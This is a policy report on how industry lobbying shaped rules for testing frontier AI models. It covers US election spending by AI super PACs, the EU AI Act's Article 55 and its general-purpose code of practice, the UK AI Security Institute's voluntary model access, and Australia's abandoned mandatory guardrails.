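Bores, Leading the Future's most prominent target, lost his Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. The group's largest bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Its Republican arm and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on Graham, who lost in November in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two frontier safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, who had championed Colorado's original AI Act. It also backed several Republicans who lost.

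### What the election results show about influence

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but these rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. Public First backed fewer candidates and lost several Republicans in a year when Democrats took the House by 259 seats to 173. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the strong national swing towards Democrats. That swing also explains Graham's defeat better than her support from AI investors does.

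The Bores race is harder to interpret than either side admits. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat, but Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Attack advertisements might work better than supportive ones, or voters might have preferred another candidate for local reasons, and one race isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

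Whatever its cause, Bores's defeat could still discourage other legislators from writing safety bills. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out" on AI safety, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Such an effect would be very hard to measure, because the evidence would be bills that nobody introduced.

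The bills that did go ahead suggest that any such effect had limits. The Illinois House passed its audit law with no votes against, two months after Leading the Future spent heavily in the state's congressional primary, though the group had not threatened the state legislators who were voting. In Congress, Trahan made her bill stricter five months after Bores lost, but by then her party was about to control the House.

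Support for a friendly legislator is just as difficult to interpret. Leading the Future backed Obernolte in his primary on 2 June, and two days later he and Trahan published the draft that would have frozen state laws. The draft is 269 pages long, so work on it must have begun before the primary, and the group told Fox News that it was supporting "proven legislative champions" (*Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*, 2026). The money may have rewarded a position he already held. To show that the money changed anyone's position, researchers would need to find legislators who supported state AI laws, received help from the group and then voted to override those laws.

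## The European Union's code for general-purpose AI models

Most of the American state laws require developers to publish safety plans and follow them. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to keep binding duties of this kind out of the Act. The argument then moved to a code of practice that explains how to meet the duty. While experts were drafting the code, the companies it would cover had better access to them than anyone else did.

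### The fight over foundation models in 2023

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. Its draft regulated AI by use, so software that screened job applicants would face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme because the same model could screen applicants and filter spam. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on developers of "foundation models", then the usual name for general-purpose models. National governments still had to agree, and they negotiated with the Parliament and the Commission in private.

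Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes the lobbying that followed. The group campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, but it worked from official meeting records and documents obtained through freedom of information requests. Senior Commission officials reported 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with companies or trade associations. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles. In September, Microsoft asked governments to remove references to independent experts from the rules on foundation models. The US government had suggested in August that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

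By October the negotiators were considering a top tier for the most capable models, which outside auditors would check regularly. Google wanted them to reject the tier. Microsoft argued that the rules should cover only the most capable models, and the negotiators later limited the heavier duties in roughly this way. But Microsoft's paper appeared to draw on inside knowledge of the talks, so it may have reflected the negotiators' thinking rather than influenced it.

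The most serious threat to the rules came from European governments. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser and lobbyist for Mistral, a French developer founded that spring with about 20 employees. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). In its lobbying papers, the company argued that the law should regulate applications of AI, not the models themselves.

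In November, France, Germany and Italy took the same position in an informal paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing what a model can do, its limits and how the developer tested it. A governance body could check the cards, but developers would face no sanctions at first. Governments could add sanctions later if developers repeatedly broke the codes, but only after studying the effects. The three countries also opposed separate tiers of rules for more and less capable models.

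This plan set no standard for how good a test had to be, so Northlight, the hypothetical developer, could have tested Heron for five days, reported that on its model card and released the model.

Industry groups welcomed the move. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) backed limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency, and CCIA Europe led 15 associations that wanted rules only for high-risk uses. The paper angered Parliament's negotiators, and one official called it "a declaration of war" (Euractiv, 2023, *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models*). Axel Voss, a German conservative who had criticised earlier proposals as too broad, said Parliament could not accept it (Meyer, 2023, *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*).

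The negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. Developers of most general-purpose models would have only transparency and copyright duties. Developers of models above a threshold of training compute would have binding duties on evaluation and risk, and could be fined for breaching them. The three governments therefore lost the argument over tiers and sanctions, but largely got their way on smaller models.

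There is good evidence that the two European companies influenced their own governments. Aleph Alpha's request is on record, and Germany adopted almost the same position. Stanislas Polu, founder of the French company Dust, said after a dinner with President Macron that he had made a point one week and the state's highest office had made an announcement based on it the next. Both governments also wanted domestic AI companies to succeed, so they may have needed little persuading.

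It is harder to show that the companies shaped the final law. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called it "perfectly manageable", which is unsurprising because Corporate Europe Observatory thought in March 2024 that only GPT-4 was above the threshold. But the Act does include rules on models, even though Aleph Alpha had asked for none.

Microsoft had more success with its request about independent experts, whom the article on evaluation does not mention. However, the talks were secret, and the negotiators may have had a practical reason to leave the experts out, since few outside organisations could test a frontier model in 2023.

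### What Article 55 and the code require

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and California's laws. Heron's training took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, 20 times the Act's threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

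Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, developers of these models have four main duties. They must evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including through adversarial testing such as red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

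The Act does not specify how long a test should last or what counts as an acceptable result. The code of practice fills those gaps. Signing it is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every developer of a covered model, so a company that refuses to sign has to show compliance in another way. Signing does not guarantee compliance.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns the duty into a series of steps:

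1. The developer writes a safety framework and defines measurable levels of risk. It finishes this at least two weeks before release and gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people.
3. It tests the model for each risk, using methods at least as good as the state of the art and trying as hard as a capable attacker would.
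4. It compares the results with its risk levels, leaving a margin for error.
5. If the risk is unacceptable, it holds the model back, restricts it or adds safeguards, and then assesses it again.
6. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for going ahead.

The code says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Heron's testers needed 15 business days to find its hacking ability, so with 20 they would have found it with about a week left.

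The developer still sets the risk levels and decides whether its own model is acceptable. No official approves the release, but the AI Office receives the developer's reasoning and can challenge risk levels that are too lenient.

### Who drafted the code

In September 2024 the European Commission appointed 13 outside experts to lead the drafting. Nine of them worked on the safety chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and collected comments after each. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists three ways to comment: a survey, working group meetings, and workshops for model providers (the companies that develop the models).

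Only providers could attend those workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report written with the German group LobbyControl, draws on interviews with participants and leaked lobbying papers. Nearly 400 organisations took part in the drafting, but the reported list for the workshops included only about 30 companies, 15 of them American. The other organisations did not receive the minutes that sources said they had been promised. In the larger meetings, they submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones the AI Office should answer, but they couldn't unmute themselves or type comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

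The two groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, and the think tank CEPS had the largest American technology companies as paying members. These organisations prepared meetings and summarised comments, so they could have affected which arguments the drafters noticed. The report does not show that they distorted anything. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said the ties were not automatically a conflict of interest.

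The Commission did not answer the groups' questions before they published. In June, the groups took their complaint about the consultants to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). They said the Commission had still not responded to their criticism (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025).

When the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, presented company involvement as a strength, calling the code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", as quoted in AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In a statement accompanying the text, the chairs and vice-chairs described themselves as independent experts. They said they had drawn on comments from providers, civil society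 and other experts, and had faced difficult trade-offs.

The Commission's approach has some merit, because drafters have to ask the people who run tests whether a test is feasible, and companies will not discuss unreleased models in front of competitors and campaigners. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. However, these points do not explain why the AI Office could not share edited minutes.

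Critics thought the access problem got worse as the text was being finished. In late June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access at that stage.

The change that most clearly matches a company request concerns discrimination. The second draft treated large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk that developers had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked in identical wording for this assessment to be optional, and the third draft made it so. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act wrote to Virkkunen expressing "grave concern" about the drafts, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

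The drafters may also have had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced capabilities, but much weaker models can also discriminate on a large scale. The companies' request was therefore probably one of several causes. The final code still lists non-discrimination among the subjects a developer should consider when looking for further risks.

### How the clause on outside evaluators changed

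The first draft of the code put outside testing back into the European rules. The Decoder quotes the draft's commitment to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", which the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" could carry out.

The final text requires developers to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model, unless one of two exemptions applies. The clause no longer names the AI Office as a tester. The drafters also replaced the vague "sufficient" with detailed terms on access, time and the evaluators' qualifications.

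The first exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on a set of quick tests, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must know of no other difference that would make it more dangerous. This avoids repeating a month of work for a cheaper version of an old model, but the quick tests might miss a danger that takes weeks to find. A model already on the market when the chapter came out can serve as the earlier model even if it never went through the code's full assessment, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think it unsafe.

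The second exemption applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any. The code suggests a public call open for 20 business days. Without an evaluator, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, but it can still release the model.

This exemption closely resembles a proposal from outside the industry. A think tank called interface wanted outside assessment by default, with exemptions only if a four-week search (20 business days) found nobody suitable. Researchers had also asked for better access to models. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its outputs.

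The table sets the recorded requests against the outcome.

| Request | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft, on the Act in 2023 | Granted in Article 55, but the code requires outside evaluators |
| Accept experts who are only "sufficiently" independent | US government, on the Act in 2023 | The code says "independent" without that qualifier |
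| Require outside assessment unless a four-week search fails | interface, on the code | Granted, but the code adds an exemption for similar models |
| Give evaluators access to a model's internals | Tlaie and Farrell, on general-purpose models | Granted "as appropriate" |

The clause closely matches interface's proposal, although the idea of a search may already have been circulating among the working groups. Company influence on the clause is harder to trace. A participant from a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted external evaluation, though much less than the copyright rules. The exemption for similar models helps developers, but the published accounts do not name a company that asked for it. The exemption also fits a principle found elsewhere in the code, that developers need not repeat assessments that are still valid.

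The final clause gives outside evaluators firmer rights than the first draft did, but it also gives developers more ways to avoid using such evaluators. Evaluators who take part cannot veto the developer's decision, but the developer must explain to the AI Office whether and how their input affected it.

The code also covers testing after release. Developers must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. CAISI's staff had no comparable right to publish when officials told them to stop in 2026.

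### Signatures, refusals and the call for a pause

The code was of little use to the Commission unless the big companies signed it, and they used this as leverage during the drafting. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and said it would not sign without major changes. Google also expressed doubts. An anonymous lobbying paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, called the same draft's rules "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous".

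The day after the Commission published the final text, Meta, Google and OpenAI were still undecided about signing, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. About two dozen companies had signed by early August, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

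Meta's objection has some basis when applied to outside evaluators, because Article 55 does not mention them. The Act's introductory text mentions independent external testing, but as an alternative to internal testing. The 2023 success, which may have been Microsoft's, therefore gave companies a better argument in 2025.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Its objections concerned other parts of the code, particularly copyright, so it accepted the chapter that deals with testing. Meta and xAI remain bound by the Act itself.

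In early July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also called for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses of AI. The Commission said there would be no pause.

The US government had also pressed for a pause in the Act. In February, Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that European rules could kill the technology, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs on countries that taxed or fined American technology companies. In April, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the code, as Euronews (2025) reports, and argued for the pause. European lawmakers feared that the Commission would dilute the rules under this pressure (Fortune (2025)).

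The Commission published the code more than two months after the 2 May deadline, but the pressure for a pause failed, and the duties on model providers took effect on schedule on 2 August 2025. American pressure may still have softened the text, but the Mission's letter arrived after the third draft had appeared, so the letter cannot explain the changes in that draft.

### What the Omnibus delayed

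The companies later got part of the delay they wanted, though not for the rules on models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws. The part on AI postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or controls access to education.

Negotiators failed to agree at a meeting on 28 April 2026. The Council of the EU (2026) lists the disputes left for the next meeting, including a ban on AI-generated intimate images, the overlap with product-safety laws, and the division of powers between the AI Office and national authorities. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. It delayed those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and duties for AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

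News reports that the EU has "delayed the AI Act" are misleading about frontier models, because the Omnibus did not change the start date for Article 55.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the Commission's proposals with the positions of large technology companies and their trade associations. Companies are on record asking for a delay to the high-risk rules before the Commission proposed one. But the technical standards that companies were supposed to use were also late, and a government might postpone rules for that reason alone. The Commission refused a similar request to pause the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties did not depend on the late standards, because developers could use the code, which came out before the duties began. This difference suggests that the missing standards contributed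 to the high-risk delay.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, developers had to comply with the duties for general-purpose models, but the Commission could not enforce them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes this as a grace period in which companies could work with the AI Office.

Anthropic had signed the code when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, about eight weeks after the duties began. UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with the model, compared with the code's 20 business days. This doesn't prove a breach, because other evaluators might have had longer, or Anthropic might have relied on the exemption for similar models. But even if Anthropic had breached the code, nobody could have fined it.

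Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to a model, order a recall and impose fines. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. A developer that refuses can be fined, so the AI Office, unlike CAISI, does not depend on developers' goodwill. However, the Act provides for these tests to check compliance and investigate risks, not as a routine step before every release, so they only partly make up for the removal of the AI Office from the clause on outside evaluators.

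Little is public so far about how the Commission has used these powers. It can request information without announcing it, and a case that ends in a fine would probably take much longer than a few months. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the Commission can't yet hold their developers to the full rules.

### Who writes the technical standards

The code is supposed to be temporary. Article 53 of the EU AI Act lets developers rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is published, and Article 55 has the same rule for systemic-risk models. A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

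The bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, have a joint committee on AI. Its first task was to write standards for high-risk uses, and it missed the original 2025 deadline. National standards bodies send experts to the committee, many of whom work for companies or consultancies.

Someone involved in technology standards told Corporate Europe Observatory anonymously in 2023 that companies gain influence on such committees because the work takes hours every week, which most nonprofits can't spare. A company might have one employee in a group and also pay six or seven consultants who sit in it, and the consultants don't have to say who their clients are. The participant called the process "so captured" that the AI standards would not reflect the spirit of the Act. This is one person's account, and the confidentiality rules the participant complained about make it hard to check.

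If the committee later writes a standard for evaluating general-purpose models, it will have to revisit how long tests should last and when a developer needs outside evaluators. A company that failed to shorten the code's 20 days could try again in the committee, where fewer outsiders would be watching.

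## Mandatory testing plans dropped in the United Kingdom and Australia

The EU made model evaluation a legal duty despite opposition from three of its largest members. The United Kingdom and Australia also planned binding rules, but neither adopted them. In 2024, Britain's Labour Party promised a law on the most powerful models, but its government had not introduced one by November 2026. Australia published a plan for mandatory testing in September 2024 and dropped it 15 months later.

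### What companies agreed to at Bletchley

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Leaders of ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, joined a session on testing. In its press release, the UK Government presented the result as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe.

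The agreed text, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), was vaguer. The participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, and said tests should take place before and after release. But the text did not oblige companies to hand over models, and it set no deadline, level of access or penalty.

Under the same text, each government was to ensure that outsiders evaluated the frontier models developed in its country. Most frontier developers are American, so on a literal reading the US government had the main responsibility. Under another clause, other governments remained responsible for protecting their citizens from models used in their countries, but the clause gave them no right to examine those models.

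By spring 2024 the arrangement seemed to be failing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with UK AISI before release, and only London-based Google DeepMind had, according to a Politico report summarised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. That list may have been incomplete, since developers have commercial reasons not to disclose that they have shared an unreleased model.

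In May the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish the developer's justification. Its report, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, describes such refusals as contravening the Bletchley agreement. They would certainly have fallen short of what Sunak had announced, but it is hard to find a clause in the agreement that they broke.

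Access soon improved, though no law required it. According to TechRepublic, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that August that the company had worked with UK AISI to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June. The joint tests with the American institute followed in the autumn. The bad publicity may have helped, or the institute may have needed a few months to become useful to developers.

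### Labour's promise and the repeated delays

In February 2024, Sunak's government said that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced systems and that it would consider binding requirements, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

Labour went further in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, which promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that the planned law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. The law would have been narrow, since a developer that already shared its models would have lost little except the option to stop sharing them. But that option gives a developer much of its power over a tester.

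The bill was then delayed several times, and the reasons changed. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. That month, Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, and the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name.

By summer, the explanation was that ministers wanted a "comprehensive" bill. SEC Newgate, a communications consultancy, warned that this might not appear until mid-2026. The wider bill was also meant to deal with copyright. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, AI and copyright had just dominated the last stage of a long parliamentary fight over a separate data bill. Attaching a short testing law to that dispute was likely to delay the law, whether or not anyone intended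 it.

Ministers also had a broader argument against new law. Asked in a parliamentary question in July 2025 whether UK AISI would get statutory powers, the junior minister Feryal Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that the government believed existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. This approach suits software that sorts job applications, but a regulator that waits for a hospital or bank to use a frontier model cannot test it before release.

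By September 2025 the government seemed not to have published even a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. A Labour supporter of the law blamed "competing priorities" in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Public opposition does not seem to have been the reason, since City AM cites YouGov polling in which 96% of respondents wanted audits of powerful systems and 90% wanted developers to get approval before training frontier models.

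Officials returned to the idea in 2026 and worked on a way to require testing before launch. The Guardian reported on 18 September that this work had lapsed in the last months of Keir Starmer's government. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister that summer, and the department behind the work, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was abolished. Its closure probably made restarting the work harder, but it cannot explain why the work stopped under Starmer. AI kept its political rank, however, because Burnham brought the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, into the cabinet.

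### How much the companies had to do with it

British records are much less useful than California's for tracing industry influence. Anthropic's letter on California's SB 1047 listed changes that can be checked against the bill's final text. In Britain, the government published no bill and apparently held no consultation, so companies had no occasion to file public comments.

Ministers publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations, but entries usually describe the subject in only a few words. Fuller records can also leave out important details. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes calls Burnham made in late November 2026 to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Burnham asked how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. Downing Street did not publish their answers or anything they asked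 for in return.

Developers preferred voluntary testing to a law. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were concentrating on closer relationships with testing bodies. Good voluntary access makes a law look less urgent, so a company could reduce the pressure for one without asking a minister to drop it. The access also helps the institute do its job.

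The government had its own reasons to want good relations with AI companies. It signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July, and it wanted AI companies to invest in Britain. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), which draws on dozens of interviews, many with officials and advisers, describes a government that believed AI could solve all its problems. Ministers who believed this might have delayed a testing law even if no company had asked them to.

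The best-documented reason for the first delay is therefore that the government wanted to align with Washington. Companies may also have contributed by pressing the government directly or by influencing American policy, but there is no published request from them to compare with the outcome. It is unclear from the public record why the 2026 work lapsed.

### How UK AISI gets models without a statute

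UK AISI relies on voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. In August 2026, Narayan told Reuters that the institute had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model from a Western company, and that the United States was the only other country with such access, according to CNA's *Britain says it is open to AI regulation*. He said he would look at regulation if circumstances changed, but did not want to obsess over the mechanism.

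Like CAISI, the institute has expertise that makes cooperation worthwhile for developers, and what it finds before models are released is the main argument for this approach. But a developer that agrees to testing can still limit what testers learn. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, argues in *Safety first?* that evaluators will find it very hard to tell whether a model has unforeseen dangerous capabilities if they don't know what data went into it. Many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current testing practices suit companies better than they suit the public or regulators.

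### The American request to withhold models

On 1 September 2026, within weeks of Narayan's interview, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access.

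Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, headed by Sean Cairncross, who had reportedly also helped stop CAISI from publishing its findings. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

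A senior American official explained that the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the official as saying that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". De Zoete said UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is hard to reconcile with a complete ban. The two accounts could both be true if the Americans reviewed Astra first and then gave the British access.

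Executive Order 14409 had made this problem possible by not specifying whether allied testers could have access to a model during the American review. That review was voluntary, and the White House reportedly made a request rather than an order. But Anthropic had lost two products to export controls in June, so it had good reason not to refuse.

The companies may not have wanted the restriction. British officials had seen the withholding of Mythos 5.1 as part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to a Financial Times report cited by ITPro. The White House request is a simpler explanation, though Anthropic has not confirmed that it was the reason. Companies that had shared models with UK AISI for two years would have gained little by stopping.

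The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* credits the reversal to lobbying by Narayan. His mention of Gemini doesn't show that the institute received Mythos 5.1, because the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and he did not name every model the institute had received.

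Narayan acknowledged the weakness of the arrangement. "When you’re reliant on someone else’s technology, you have to be clear-eyed", he told reporters, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In July, members of Parliament had already warned in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain might not be able to count on its allies for critical technology.

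A British testing law would have been of limited help in September. Suppose Northlight, the invented developer from earlier, is American, and British law requires it to give UK AISI 30 days with Heron before selling it in Britain. If the US government tells Northlight not to share Heron, the company can obey both governments only by keeping Heron out of Britain. That would protect British customers from an untested product, but UK AISI still wouldn't have the model, and criminals elsewhere could use it against British hospitals. The law would work much better against a developer that simply disliked being tested, because it would lose British sales by refusing.

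### Parliament reopens the question

In September 2026 a committee of MPs and peers called for an AI bill and a single oversight body with power to punish companies. The committee complained that British regulators cannot test a model before release or block its release if the risk is unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. The bill had no government backing, and bills without it rarely become law.

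Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He promised to look at reporting of serious AI incidents and to explore stronger protections in a cyber security bill already before Parliament. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) attributes part of the difficulty to disagreement inside the government over how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

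The most detailed parliamentary proposal, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came on 18 November. It identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models, check developers' safety claims or stop a release. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but MPs found that developers used different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them.

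The House of Commons select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, UK AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent checks, pause high-risk training, and delay or ban a release.

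Keeping the regulator separate could preserve some of UK AISI's good relations with developers, because its staff would not be issuing the penalties. But developers would know that its findings might reach the regulator, so they might volunteer less information beyond what the law required.

On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous point at which systems could build their successors without human control. He announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Downing Street says he asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, though for the time being they could still decline.

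### Australia's ten guardrails

Australia got further than Britain in one respect, because it published its plan. In September 2024 Ed Husic, the industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Organisations that developed or used such systems would have to:

1. set up and publish a process for who is accountable;
2. manage risks;
3. protect their systems and check the quality and origin of data;
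4. test models and systems, and monitor them after release;
5. make sure people can oversee the system and intervene;
6. tell users when they are dealing with AI or its output;
7. give people affected by AI a way to challenge it;
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain;
9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance;
10. carry out assessments to show that they comply.

Under the proposals paper, a system could count as high risk because of its intended or foreseeable use, such as making decisions about people's jobs or health. Advanced general-purpose models would also count as high risk, because nobody could foresee all their uses. Frontier developers would therefore have had to test their models regardless of what customers used them for.

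However, the paper allowed the developer, an outside body or a regulator to do the assessments, so the guardrails were not a plan for government testing before every release. It also left open whether the government would amend existing laws, pass a framework law or write a single AI Act. Depending on the details, Northlight might have satisfied the fourth guardrail by testing Heron for five days, or might have needed an outsider to confirm that five days was enough.

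A Senate committee supported the stronger version in November 2024. It recommended a dedicated AI law covering the whole economy and wanted general-purpose models explicitly listed as high-risk. But Husic lost his ministerial post after the May 2025 election, and his successor, Tim Ayres, was less committed to the idea. Husic continued to call for an AI Act as a backbencher.

### Why Australia dropped the guardrails

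In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing work on the mandatory guardrails. It said the government should first review existing laws for gaps and write AI-specific rules only as a last resort. It estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade.

That figure is an estimate of what AI might contribute, not of what the guardrails would cost. A testing rule for a few foreign developers might hardly affect that contribution, but a duty on every business that used AI to sort job applications could affect it more. The commission had a stronger case for a review, because privacy, consumer and discrimination laws already covered many of the harms that worried Husic, and businesses would gain nothing from duplicate rules.

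The government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan dropped the ten mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws and regulators. Much like the commission, the government argued that existing laws were a strong foundation, that regulators knew their own sectors, and that new rules could follow where gaps appeared. But the commission had recommended a pause until a review was complete, and the plan gave no date for returning to the guardrails.

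Business groups, including the Tech Council of Australia and the Business Council of Australia, had also argued for building on existing law. The outcome matches their position, but it matches the commission's advice more closely, since the commission had recommended halting work on these particular guardrails. Companies make submissions to the commission's inquiries, so industry arguments may have reached the government partly through the commission, an independent adviser. The change of minister is another plausible cause, and the government also wanted investment in data centres. Industry influence is likely, but it would be difficult to show that the guardrails would have survived without it.

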